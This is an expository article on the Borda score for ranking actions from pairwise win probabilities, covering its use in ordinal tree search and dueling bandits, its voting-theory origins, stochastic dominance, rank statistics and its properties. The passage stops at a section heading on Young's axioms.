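# Borda scores for ranking actions from pairwise win probabilities, and the axioms behind them

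## What the Borda score measures and how it is computed

The Borda score ranks options using pairwise comparisons. An option's score is its probability of beating another option, averaged over all the other options, so it lies between 0 and 1. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed an equivalent rule for counting votes, known in voting theory as the Borda count. In machine learning, the options are usually actions a program can take, and the score is useful when comparisons are easy to get but a sensible numerical reward is not.

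Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, brought the Borda score into game-tree search, where a program picks a move by trying out possible continuations. Such programs normally rate a move by the average reward of the continuations that pass through it. Joppen and Fürnkranz replaced that average with the Borda score, which they recommended because an action that always beats all others scores 1, an action that always loses to all others scores 0, and two actions with equal outcomes score the same.

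### From outcomes to a score

Ordinal outcomes are results that can be ranked from best to worst but have no meaningful distance between them. For example, a medical treatment may leave a patient healthy, unchanged or dead. The order is clear, but a doctor can't tell from it whether the step from dead to unchanged is twice or a thousand times as large as the step from unchanged to healthy.

The order is enough to decide which of two actions did better on a given occasion. Write $X_a$ for the outcome of action a, which varies from one trial to the next. The win probability of a over b is

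$$P(a \succ b) = \Pr(X_a > X_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(X_a = X_b),$$

where ">" means "better than". A tie counts as half a win for each side. In expectation this amounts to tossing a coin whenever two outcomes are equal, as Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a survey of learning from pairwise comparisons. Because half of the tie probability goes to each side, P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ a) always add up to 1. Without the rule, two actions that always produced the same outcome would each have a win probability of 0 against the other, as though both had lost.

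The win-probability matrix is the table of these numbers for every ordered pair of actions. Each row holds one action's chances against all its opponents, and with n actions the Borda score is the average of the row:

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, define the same score in words as the probability that an action beats an opponent drawn uniformly at random. The weights on the other actions in the average form the opponent distribution. The standard score gives every opponent the same weight, 1/(n−1), regardless of how weak it is or how closely it resembles another opponent.

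Four simulated treatments illustrate the arithmetic. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021) used them to test their algorithms in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a longer paper with the same title as the first. Wellbeing is measured from 0 (death) to 1 (the best possible result). Treatment A gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while B gives 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. C is no treatment and always gives 0.6, and D is a mild remedy that always gives 0.7.

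A beats C whenever it gives 1, so its win probability there is 0.8, and the same holds against D. Against B the tie rule comes in. A wins outright when it gives 1 and B gives 0, which happens with chance 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Both give 1 with chance 0.16 and both give 0 with chance 0.16, so the two tie with chance 0.32, and half of that brings A's win probability to 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. D beats C every time. The full matrix follows, with each row's average at the end:

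| Treatment | against A | against B | against C | against D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | – | 0 | 1/3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | – | 2/3 |

The Borda score depends on how often an action wins, not by how much. D does only slightly better than C, but it does so every time, so it earns a full point against C, more than A earns against any action. The resulting order, A, D, C, B, matches the order by average wellbeing (0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2), but different ratings can change the order by average. If someone rates the steady outcomes of C and D at 0.85 and 0.9 instead of 0.6 and 0.7, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same, and so does every entry in the matrix, but the averages now put D first, C second and A third. This comparison doesn't settle whether a treatment that kills one patient in five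 deserves first place. In the simulations, dozens of patients died in 500 treatments under the algorithm that used the plain Borda score.

The four scores add up to 2, and for n actions the sum is always n/2. Adding all the scores means adding every entry in the matrix and dividing by n−1. The entries fall into n(n−1)/2 pairs, P(a ≻ b) with P(b ≻ a), and each pair adds up to 1. So

$$\sum_a B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{n}{2},$$

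and the average score is 1/2 whatever the actions are like. Four excellent treatments and four terrible ones have the same average. An action can gain only at the expense of the others, which makes the score a measure of standing within one set of options. Joppen and Fürnkranz accordingly warn against comparing scores across two different positions in a game: a move that scores 0.7 among bad alternatives may be worse than one that scores 0.4 among good ones.

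Some papers, such as *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024), average over all n actions, including the action itself. With an action's chance against itself set at 1/2, this version equals ((n−1)B(a) + 1/2)/n. It moves every score a little towards 1/2 (treatment A drops from 0.8 to 0.725, and treatment B rises from 0.2 to 0.275) but never changes the ranking.

### Duels and stored outcomes

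In practice the learner doesn't know the matrix, and there are two ways to estimate it. One is to run direct duels, a setting researchers call dueling bandits. The learner picks two actions and observes only which one wins. For example, a search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods and record which method's links people click. The estimate of P(a ≻ b) is the number of duels a won against b divided by the total number of duels between them. Busa-Fekete and colleagues caution that this estimate may be somewhat biased, because the learner's choice of which pairs to compare depends on the results so far.

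The other way is to try actions one at a time, keep a record of the outcomes, and compare the records afterwards. Joppen and Fürnkranz took this route. For each action they count how often each outcome level o has occurred, and turn the counts into proportions P(o | a). Writing P(o^< | b) for the proportion of b's outcomes that are worse than o, the estimate is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\left(P(o^{<} \mid b) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(o \mid b)\right).$$

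This is the same as comparing every stored outcome of a with every stored outcome of b, counting 1 for a win and 1/2 for a tie, and dividing by the number of pairs. Statisticians have long used that count, the Mann–Whitney statistic, to test whether one group tends to have larger values than another. The medical statistics paper *Longitudinal Extension of the Win Odds for Ordinal Repeated Measurements* notes that dividing the count by the number of pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the win probability, with ties counted as half-wins. *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* derives the same estimate by substituting the observed distributions for the true ones in the definition of the win probability.

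Joppen and Fürnkranz give an example with three stored outcomes for each of two actions: 0.1, 1 and 0.1 for a, and 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25 for b. Action a wins three of the nine pairs, all with its outcome of 1, so P(a ≻ b) is 1/3, even though a has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3. Suppose a fourth trial of a gives 0.3. Compared with b's three outcomes, it wins once, ties once and loses once, which scores 1.5 out of 3, or 0.5. The probability can be updated without recounting the earlier pairs by giving the old estimate a weight of 3/4 and the new result a weight of 1/4, which yields 0.375. Even with this shortcut, Joppen and Fürnkranz found that updating the score took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average.

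Using stored outcomes takes fewer trials than running duels, though. With ten actions, one trial of each gives a rough first estimate of every entry in the matrix, while it takes 45 duels to compare every pair once.

The two methods do not always give the same matrix. Suppose each day's conditions are poor, fair or good with equal chance, and that b's outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 on those days while a's are 2, 3 and 4. If the two actions duel on the same day, a wins every time. If a program stores their outcomes separately and then compares all pairs, it also compares b's good days with a's poor days, and P(a ≻ b) is 7/9, counting ties as half. Comparing stored outcomes this way treats the two trials as independent, while a duel can also reflect conditions the actions share.

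Duels can produce matrices that independent outcomes cannot. In rock, paper, scissors, each option beats the next with certainty, in a cycle. Independent outcomes can also form cycles, but only weaker ones. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) describes a well-known example, four dice by the statistician Bradley Efron, in which each die beats the next with probability 2/3, the highest value possible for a cycle of four. It traces the underlying discovery to a 1959 note by Steinhaus and Trybuła. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic, 2020) gives a short proof that independent outcomes cannot form a cycle of certain wins. If a's outcome were always below b's, and b's always below c's, then a's would always be below c's, and c could not also lose to a.

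### Borda's points and the sum of pairwise votes

Borda designed his rule for elections, where voters' rankings supply the comparisons. It is a positional voting rule, which gives each candidate points for its place on each ballot and adds them up. Positional rules can assign any points as long as a higher place never earns fewer than a lower one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Voting Methods* lists several, including plurality, the ordinary one-vote system, which gives 1 point for first place and 0 for every other. With m candidates, the Borda count gives m−1 points for first place, m−2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last.

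Borda argued in *On elections by ballot* that points should fall by equal steps from one rank to the next, because a ballot that ranks A over B over C gives no reason to place B closer to A than to C. He illustrated the rule with 21 electors, of whom one ranked the candidates ABC, seven ACB, seven BCA and six CBA. A wins on first places alone, with 8 votes against 7 for B and 6 for C, although 13 of the 21 electors put A last. If a first place earns 3 points, a second 2 and a third 1, the order reverses, with C getting 47 points, B 42 and A 37.

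He then counted the same ballots as three two-way elections. B beats A by 13 votes to 8, C beats A by 13 to 8, and C beats B by 13 to 8. Each candidate's votes over its two contests add up to 26 for C, 21 for B and 16 for A. Each total is 21 lower than the candidate's points because Borda gave one point even for last place on each of the 21 ballots. The modern scale gives 0 for last place, which removes the difference.

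Points and pairwise votes match for any number of candidates m. A candidate in place k on a ballot ranks above m−k others, so it earns m−k points from that voter and would get that voter's support in m−k of its two-way contests. Summed over all voters, its points therefore equal its pairwise votes. Dividing its votes against each opponent by the number of voters gives the share of voters who prefer it to that opponent. The average of these shares over all m−1 opponents is the Borda score, with P(a ≻ b) now standing for the chance that a randomly chosen voter ranks a above b. In Borda's example the scores are 26/42, 21/42 and 16/42, or about 0.62, 0.5 and 0.38, and they add up to 3/2 as they should.

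Borda's colleague and rival, the Marquis de Condorcet, read the same two-way contests differently. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other one by a majority or, for actions, one whose win probability is above one half against every opponent. (Some papers require only at least one half.) C is the Condorcet winner in Borda's election, and treatment A is the Condorcet winner among the four treatments. A Condorcet winner need not exist. Efron's four dice have faces 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0; 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3; 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2; and 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, and each die is more likely than not to lose to one of the others. Akash and colleagues cite a real data set on ranking web pages, MSLR-WEB10k, that also has no Condorcet winner. A highest Borda score always exists, though several actions may share it. In the order listed, the dice have Borda scores of 13/27, 1/2, 14/27 and 1/2, so the third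 ranks first by a narrow margin. Even when a Condorcet winner exists, another action may have the highest Borda score.

The date of Borda's proposal is uncertain. His memoir appeared in the French Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781, with a footnote saying that he had presented the ideas on 16 June 1770. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, reports that no historian has found any trace of the 1770 presentation in the archives. According to the records, Borda read a memoir on elections on 21 July 1784, a week after Condorcet had announced a book on the subject. Barnett recounts in *The French Connection* that Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, got the 1784 paper into the volume for 1781, which was then in press.

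### What the score replaces in bandits and tree search

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among a fixed set of actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. The learner picks one, sees a noisy reward, and picks again. It has to balance exploitation, choosing what has worked best so far, against exploration, trying actions it knows little about. For this it keeps a value estimate for each action, a running figure for how good the action has proved. A standard method, UCB1, always picks the action with the highest sum of average reward and exploration bonus,

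$$\bar X_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar X_j$ is the average reward of action j, $n_j$ the number of times the learner has tried it, and n the number of trials in all. After 100 trials, an action with 10 tries behind it has a bonus of about 0.96 and one with 50 tries a bonus of about 0.43, so a neglected action gets another chance unless its average is much lower.

Monte Carlo tree search applies this idea to sequences of decisions. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information* (2026) explains that it suits games that lack a good hand-written formula for judging positions. The program builds a tree of positions, with actions as branches, by repeating four steps. Selection moves down the tree from the current position, each time taking the action with the highest sum of value estimate and bonus. Expansion adds one new position. Simulation plays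 random moves from there until the game ends or reaches a depth limit. Backpropagation then uses the result to update every estimate back up the path. In the usual version, UCT, a position's value is the average reward of every episode that passed through it, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022).

Outcomes such as "healthy" and "dead" can't be averaged until someone assigns them numbers. Suppose healthy is 1, dead is 0 and unchanged is some number u in between. A treatment that cures with chance p and otherwise kills has an average of p, and leaving the patient alone has an average of u. The program therefore treats whenever p is greater than u, so the choice of u determines how many deaths it accepts per cure. Games raise a milder form of the same problem. Joppen and Fürnkranz mention that programmers often set the value of a loss at −0.5 instead of −1 to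 encourage learning, and that such changes can alter how a program plays.

Their algorithm keeps the four steps and the exploration bonus but replaces the average with B(a), which it computes at each position from the outcomes stored there. This removes the number u, but a trade-off remains. With only two options, to treat or not to treat, the score favours treatment exactly when p is above one half, whatever the outcomes are. Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge in the 2021 paper that a treatment that killed 49% of patients and cured the rest would still rank above doing nothing.

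## What follows from the definition: dominance, symmetry and bounds

The properties that Joppen and Fürnkranz listed in 2019 follow almost directly from the score being an average of numbers between 0 and 1. The average can equal 1 only if every win probability is 1, because no entry can exceed 1 to offset a lower one. So B(a) = 1 if and only if a completely dominates every other action. Likewise, because no win probability is negative, the average is 0 only if all of them are 0, so B(a) = 0 if and only if every other action completely dominates a.

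Joppen and Fürnkranz also describe complete dominance in terms of outcomes. B(a) = 1 means that there is an outcome level that a always reaches and no other action ever does. Let o be the worst outcome a can give. If a rival could give o or better, there would be some chance that a gave o while the rival matched or beat it, and a would lose at least half a point. The same argument, with better and worse swapped, covers a score of 0. Both arguments require the outcomes of different actions to be independent. In direct duels, a can win every time without any such level, as in the earlier example of two actions that share each day's conditions, where a won every duel although b did better on a good day than a did on a poor one.

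The remaining property is symmetry, which means that two actions a and a′ with the same distribution of outcomes get the same score. The proof in the 2019 paper is that all the terms in the two averages are identical. This skips a small step, because a's average includes its chance against a′, while the average for a′ includes its chance against a. Both chances are 1/2, because two independent draws from the same distribution are equally likely to come out in either order, and each action gets half of every tie. Against any third action, a and a′ have equal chances because their outcomes have the same distribution.

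Symmetry can also fail in duels. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino, 2013) gives an example. Suppose a's outcome is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. When it is 0.9 or less, the outcome of a′ is 0.1 higher, and otherwise it is 0.9 lower. The outcome of a′ then has the same distribution as a's, but a′ wins 90% of the duels. If these are the only two actions, a scores 0.1 and a′ scores 0.9.

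A score close to 1 limits how badly an action can do against any one opponent, though the limit weakens as the number of actions grows. If B(a) = 1 − ε, the shortfalls from 1 in a's row add up to (n−1)ε, so no single win probability can be below 1 − (n−1)ε. With four actions, a score of 0.95 implies a win probability of at least 0.85 against each rival. With 101 actions, an action can score 0.99 while losing to one rival every time.

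The endpoints also show why Joppen and Fürnkranz call the scale local. A treatment that always leaves the patient unchanged scores 1 if every alternative is fatal and 0 if every alternative cures. Average rewards are comparable across positions as long as every position uses the same units. They stop being comparable if a programmer rescales each reward r to (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), using the lowest and highest rewards seen at that position, as Joppen and Fürnkranz did in one variant they tested.

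### Other scores with the same properties

Many other formulas have these properties, such as averaging the squares of the win probabilities. That average still lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 only if every win probability is 1 and 0 only if every win probability is 0. Two actions with the same outcome distribution still tie, because each has a squared probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2 against the other and their remaining entries match.

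Two other simple candidates come close. One is the share of opponents that an action beats with probability above one half. The other is its minimum win probability, its chance against its most difficult opponent. For the four treatments of the earlier example, the figures are:

| Treatment | Borda score | Average of squares | Share of opponents beaten | Minimum win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
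| A | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.23 | 1/3 | 0 |
| D | 2/3 | 0.56 | 2/3 | 0.2 |

Treatment A has a share of opponents beaten of 1, although it loses one time in five to each rival, and treatment B has a share of 0, although it wins one time in five. This measure therefore fails the "only if" part of the property at both ends. The minimum win probability satisfies the property at the top but not at the bottom, because C gets 0 for never beating D, even though it beats B 80% of the time.

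The average of squared win probabilities passes every test but can rank actions differently from the Borda score. Take a drug that cures 70% of patients and kills the rest, a mild remedy that always brings some improvement, and no treatment, which always leaves the patient unchanged. The drug beats each alternative with probability 0.7, so its Borda score is 0.7. The remedy beats the drug with probability 0.3 and no treatment with certainty, so its Borda score is 0.65. With squares, the drug scores 0.49 and the remedy scores (0.09 + 1)/2 = 0.545. The remedy now ranks first because squaring favors actions whose wins are concentrated on a few opponents.

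Squaring can be replaced by any function f with f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and values strictly between 0 and 1 elsewhere. Applying f to each entry before averaging gives another score with the same properties. Ruling out these scores requires a further axiom, such as one requiring an extra tenth of win probability to add the same amount to an action's score wherever it occurs.

If the aim is only to choose an action, the properties require even less. They rank an action first if it completely dominates the rest and last if all the rest dominate it, and they make identical actions tie. Ranking by average reward also meets these requirements, as long as better outcomes get higher numbers, but it does not guarantee that a dominant action scores exactly 1. That matters somewhat in tree search, where the size of the value estimate relative to the exploration bonus affects how much the program explores.

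### The score as an expected percentile

A more informative result holds when the outcomes of different actions are independent. Pool the outcomes of all n actions, giving each action equal weight. In other words, let Z be the outcome of an action picked uniformly at random, with a itself among the candidates. The percentile of an outcome x is its standing in this pool,

$$R(x) = \Pr(Z < x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(Z = x).$$

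Now take the average percentile of a's outcomes. Z comes from each action b with probability 1/n, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R(X_a)] = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2} + \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)\Big) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} + (n-1)B(a)}{n}.$$

The 1/2 comes from comparing a with an independent copy of itself. The expected percentile rises with B(a), so both give the same ranking of actions. The expected percentile is also the Borda score you get by averaging over all n actions, including a itself.

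In the four-treatment example, the pool contains death, the steady result of C, the steady result of D and the best possible result, each with probability 1/4. Their percentiles are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Treatment A gives the best result 80% of the time and death 20% of the time, so its expected percentile is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.725, the same as its average over all four treatments found earlier.

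So the Borda score does average numbers attached to outcomes, just as the average reward does. The difference is that the numbers come from how common each outcome is among the available actions, where a programmer would otherwise have to choose them. This also explains the case of the treatment that kills 49% of patients. If the treatment cures with probability p and the only alternative is to do nothing, death has percentile (1−p)/4, an unchanged patient (1−p)/2 + 1/4, and a healthy one 1 − p/4. Rescaled so that death is worth 0 and health 1, "unchanged" is worth

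$$u = \frac{2-p}{3}.$$

At p = 0.51 this is about 0.497, just low enough for treatment to win. The score still relies on a value of u, but the pool determines it, so a doctor who thinks an unchanged patient is worth 0.99 cannot enter that judgement. Adding actions to the set changes the pool and so may change the implied values.

### Stochastic dominance

Complete dominance is rare because it requires a's worst outcome to be better than any outcome its rivals can produce. First-order stochastic dominance is a much weaker condition. Action a stochastically dominates b if, for every outcome level, a is at least as likely as b to reach or exceed that level, and for some level it is more likely to. For example, a drug that cures 60% of patients and kills the rest stochastically dominates one that cures 50% and kills the rest.

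The expected percentile shows that stochastic dominance always leads to a higher Borda score when outcomes are independent. List the outcome levels that occur in the pool from worst to best as $o_1, \dots, o_m$. Since an outcome's percentile is the percentile of the worst level plus all the steps up to it,

$$\mathbb{E}[R(X_a)] = R(o_1) + \sum_{k=2}^{m}\big(R(o_k) - R(o_{k-1})\big)\Pr(X_a \ge o_k).$$

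Each step is half the pooled probability of $o_{k-1}$ plus half that of $o_k$, which is positive because both levels occur in the pool. If a stochastically dominates b, every probability $\Pr(X_a \ge o_k)$ is at least as large as $\Pr(X_b \ge o_k)$, and at least one is larger, so a has the higher expected percentile and the higher score.

The proof relies only on percentiles rising from each level to the next. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) defines a as first-order stochastically dominating b if the expected value of every increasing function of the outcome is at least as high under a as under b. It then shows that, for outcomes on a line, this definition is equivalent to comparing the chances of falling at or below each level. Average reward therefore respects stochastic dominance, as the Borda score does, under any assignment of numbers to levels that preserves their order.

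The average of squared win probabilities also ranks a above b whenever a stochastically dominates b. In that case, the percentile result for a set containing only a and b implies that P(a ≻ b) is above one half. De Santis and colleagues show that improving an action's distribution never lowers its chance against a given opponent, if the dependence between the two stays the same. So a does at least as well as b against any third action c, and any score that increases with each win probability must put a ahead. The share of opponents beaten also puts a ahead, because only a gets credit for the comparison between a and b. The minimum win probability can produce a tie even when a stochastically dominates b, because both get 0 if they always lose to c.

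Stochastic dominance alone orders only two of the six pairs among the four treatments, placing A over B and D over C. The Borda score orders all six, including A and D. An action can also win more than half of its comparisons with another without stochastically dominating it. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) calls a win probability above one half "too loose" a condition to describe stochastic dominance.

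### The row-by-row condition for duels

With direct duels there may be no independent outcomes to pool. Akash and colleagues, for instance, start from the matrix itself and allow it to change from round to round. The natural substitute is to compare two rows of the matrix. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$(n-1)\big(B(a) - B(b)\big) = \big(2P(a \succ b) - 1\big) + \sum_{c \neq a,b}\big(P(a \succ c) - P(b \succ c)\big).$$

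If a wins at least half of its duels with b and does at least as well as b against each of the other actions, then B(a) is at least B(b). If any of these comparisons is strict, B(a) is greater than B(b).

Stochastic dominance guarantees this condition when outcomes are independent, but not when the same circumstances affect both actions. Suppose b gives 1, 2 and 3 on three equally likely kinds of day, and a gives 4, 1 and 2 on the same days. Action a stochastically dominates b, because its outcomes in order are 1, 2 and 4 against b's 1, 2 and 3. Yet b wins on two days out of three, so with only these two actions a scores 1/3 in duels. A program that stored the outcomes and compared all pairs would score a at 5/9. *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) notes that stochastic dominance doesn't generally imply a better than even chance of winning, and lists conditions on the dependence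 under which it does.

An action that stochastically dominates another can also do worse against a third action. In another example from De Santis and colleagues, one player draws two random numbers and keeps the lower, and a second player keeps the higher of the same two. A third player draws three new numbers and keeps the highest. The third player's result stochastically dominates the second's, but the second player always beats the first, while the third beats the first only 90% of the time. The third player still gets the highest Borda score, 0.75 against the second's 0.7, because it beats the second player in 60% of duels. A learner that observes only duels can check the row-by-row condition, but can't tell from the matrix whether one action's outcomes stochastically dominate another's.

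### Ranks and the Mann–Whitney statistic

For stored outcomes, the estimated Borda score is an average of Mann–Whitney statistics. With $U_{ab}$ for the statistic that compares a with b, and $m_a$ and $m_b$ for the numbers of stored outcomes,

$$\hat B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a}\frac{U_{ab}}{m_a m_b}.$$

If every action has the same number of outcomes, a program can get the same ranking of actions from a single sort. It sorts all N outcomes from worst to best and ranks them from 1 to N, giving tied outcomes the average of their ranks. To estimate an action's expected percentile, it subtracts 1/2 from the action's mean rank and divides the result by N. The action with the highest mean rank therefore has the highest Borda score.

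*Ranks and Pseudo-Ranks* (Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues, 2018) uses three dice to show that this shortcut fails when the numbers of outcomes are unequal. Their faces are 9, 16, 17, 20, 21, 22; 13, 14, 15, 18, 19, 26; and 10, 11, 12, 23, 24, 25. The first die beats the second with probability 7/12, the second beats the third with the same probability, and so does the third against the first. By symmetry, all three have a Borda score of 1/2. But if two thirds of all rolls come from the first die, a twelfth from the second and a quarter from the third, the expected standings in the combined rolls are 0.486, 0.465 and 0.549, so the third die looks best. With shares of a quarter, two thirds and a twelfth, they are 0.549, 0.486 and 0.465, so the third die looks worst. More rolls in the same shares don't correct the error, because it comes from weighting the dice unequally.

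An ordinary sort weights each opponent by its number of stored outcomes, whereas the Borda score weights all opponents equally. The difference matters in tree search, where the program deliberately tries some actions far more often than others. Brunner and colleagues recommend pseudo-ranks, which weight the outcomes so that each group counts equally regardless of its number of observations. In simulated data from four groups, pseudo-ranks gave an estimate of 0.86 for the best group whether group sizes were equal or unequal, while ordinary ranks gave 0.94 when the sizes were unequal. Joppen and Fürnkranz's method avoids this error without pseudo-ranks by converting each action's counts into proportions before comparing pairs.

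Another way to express the score is as an average place. Suppose all n actions produce an outcome at the same time and someone ranks them from 1 for the best to n for the worst. An action's place is 1 plus the number of rivals that did better, so its expected place is n − (n−1)B(a). Rearranged, this gives

$$B(a) = \frac{n - \mathbb{E}[\text{place of } a]}{n-1}.$$

Unlike the percentile result, this formula doesn't require independence, though it does require that all the actions could run side by side.

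Medical researchers use the same formula to rank treatments across many trials. Rücker and Schwarzer (2015), in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods*, replace the win probabilities with degrees of certainty that one treatment's average effect is greater than another's. In their analysis of ten diabetes treatments, rosiglitazone scored 0.893 and placebo 0.014. Metformin and pioglitazone had the same estimated effect, but metformin scored slightly higher (0.782 against 0.775) because its estimate was more precise. These scores measure confidence about average effects, so 0.893 doesn't mean that 89% of patients do better on rosiglitazone. Rücker and Schwarzer see no major advantage in the scores over looking at the confidence intervals directly.

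### Ballots and "almost" stochastic dominance

The Borda count has the same structure. In *A correspondence between voting procedures and stochastic orderings*, Montes, Rademaker and colleagues (2020) treat a candidate's place on a randomly chosen ballot as a random quantity and prove that the Borda count ranks candidates by their expected places. Condorcet's method instead compares two candidates by which is more likely to have the better place. In one of their examples, five voters rank three candidates. The first candidate has 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 others below it on the five ballots, the second has 0, 0, 2, 0 and 2, and the third has 1, 2, 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 1, 0.8 and 1.2, so the third candidate wins the Borda count. Dividing by 2, the number of opponents, gives Borda scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6.

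The percentile formula also gives equal steps between places. Each ballot fills each of the m places exactly once, so all places are equally common in the pool, and the percentile rises by 1/m from each place to the next. For actions, by contrast, the more often an outcome occurs, the larger the step it creates.

In an election, one candidate stochastically dominates another if at least as many voters rank it among their top k for every k, and more do for some k. Montes and colleagues report that voting theorists have called this Borda-dominance, and that its main weakness is that it often leaves candidates unranked. Diss, Kamwa and Mahajne (2020), in *Borda rule as an almost first-order stochastic dominance rule*, proposed choosing the candidate that comes closest to dominating all the others. For each k, they subtract the number of voters who rank the candidate among their top k from the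 highest such number for any candidate, then add up these shortfalls.

Their example has 206 voters and four candidates:

| Candidate | First place | Top two | Top three | Total shortfall | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 44 | 85 | 163 | 71 | 292 |
| b | 49 | 112 | 176 | 26 | 337 |
| c | 47 | 94 | 128 | 94 | 269 |
| d | 66 | 121 | 151 | 25 | 338 |

No candidate dominates all the others. Candidate d has the smallest shortfall and the most Borda points, and Diss and colleagues prove that the candidate with the smallest shortfall always has the most Borda points. A candidate's Borda points are the sum of its counts, because a voter who ranks it first is counted in all three columns, one who ranks it second in two of them, and so on. Its shortfall is the sum of the highest counts, here 66 + 121 + 176 = 363, minus its Borda points. Since 363 is the same for every candidate, the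 one with the most points has the smallest shortfall.

The theorem is correct, but it offers limited support for Borda's rule, because giving every k equal weight already amounts to using equal steps between the points for successive ranks. If shortfalls in the top three count double, which is equivalent to a positional rule with 4, 3, 2 and 0 points, b's total stays at 26 while d's rises to 50, and b wins. Diss and colleagues also considered choosing the candidate that needs the fewest changes to the ballots to become dominant. They set that rule aside because it can be very slow to compute, and they don't show that it agrees with Borda's. A candidate that dominates all the others wins under every positional rule, so the choice of points matters only when no such candidate exists.

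### Where the score and the mean part

Percentiles and rewards can give different rankings. In Joppen and Fürnkranz's example, action a has outcomes 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and action b has outcomes 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. Action a has the higher average, but b has the higher Borda score. In the pool of six outcomes, the percentiles are 1/6 for 0.1, 5/12 for 0.25, 7/12 for 0.3, 3/4 for 0.35 and 11/12 for 1. The rise from 0.35 to 1 is more than four times as large as the rise from 0.1 to 0.25 in reward, but only two thirds as large in percentile, so a's one high outcome can't raise its Borda score enough to offset its two low ones.

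Replacing the 1 with any other number v above 0.35 doesn't change the score, but the average favours a only if v is greater than 0.7. Joppen and Fürnkranz describe this as a difference in loss functions: averaging penalises mistakes by their size, while comparing pairs penalises them by their frequency. They say the choice depends on the problem. If the outcomes are amounts of money that will add up over many trials, the average is the relevant figure, and following the Borda score here would cost 0.1 per trial. If someone invented the numbers to express an order, an advantage that depends on v being above 0.7 has little meaning.

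*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) replaces each numerical reward with its position among all possible rewards. With the five values in this example, a's outcomes become 1, 5 and 1, and b's become 3, 4 and 2. The order of the outcomes is unchanged, so the Borda scores are too, but the averages are now 7/3 and 3, which puts b first. One order-preserving choice of numbers can give a the higher average and another can give it to b exactly when their distributions differ and neither action stochastically dominates the other. The Borda score settles the ranking by using percentiles as the numbers.

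Percentiles and rewards sometimes give the same ranking. Montes, Pérez-Fernández and De Baets, in *A correspondence between methods for ranking elements of a poset*, discuss three dice with each number from 1 to 18 on exactly one face. The dice have means 28/3, 31/3 and 53/6. Their win probabilities form a cycle, in which the first beats the second with probability 5/9, the second beats the third with probability 25/36, and the third beats the first with probability 7/12. The Borda scores are 35/72, 41/72 and 32/72, in the same order as the means. The two orders must agree because a face with the number v has percentile (v − 1/2)/18, so the expected percentile is the mean on a different scale.

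The two rankings also agree for two independent actions with normally distributed outcomes, since the one with the higher mean wins more than half the time. In an example from Rücker and Schwarzer, a distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 4 beats one with mean 0 and variance 1 with probability 0.59, even though it also produces very bad results more often. With three actions, the rankings can differ. Let a have mean 1.1 and standard deviation 3, and let b and c have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. Then a beats b with probability 0.51 and c with probability 0.64, for a score of about 0.58. Action b beats c almost every time and scores about 0.74, although its mean is lower than a's.

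In *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications*, Belzunce and Martínez-Riquelme (2026) object that win probabilities ignore the size of wins and losses. In their example, two quantities each exceed the other half the time, but one wins by larger margins. They propose calling Y better than X if, for every t, Y is at least as likely to exceed X by more than t as X is to exceed Y by more than t. Y then has at least as high a mean as X and wins at least as often as it loses. The criterion can't be used for ordinal outcomes, because it requires a meaningful distance between outcomes.

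## Theorems that single out Borda among positional voting rules

Dominance, symmetry and the endpoints of the scale leave many possible scores. Voting theorists have found longer lists of requirements, called axioms, that leave only one rule. A characterization theorem states that a particular rule, and no other, satisfies such a list. The easy half of the proof checks that the rule satisfies every axiom. The hard half assumes only that an unknown rule satisfies the axioms, and derives who must win for every possible set of ballots. For each axiom, authors often add a different rule that violates it but satisfies the rest, to show that no axiom is redundant.

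*Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 2006) surveys more than forty characterization theorems. H. P. Young published the standard one for Borda in 1974.

### Young's four axioms

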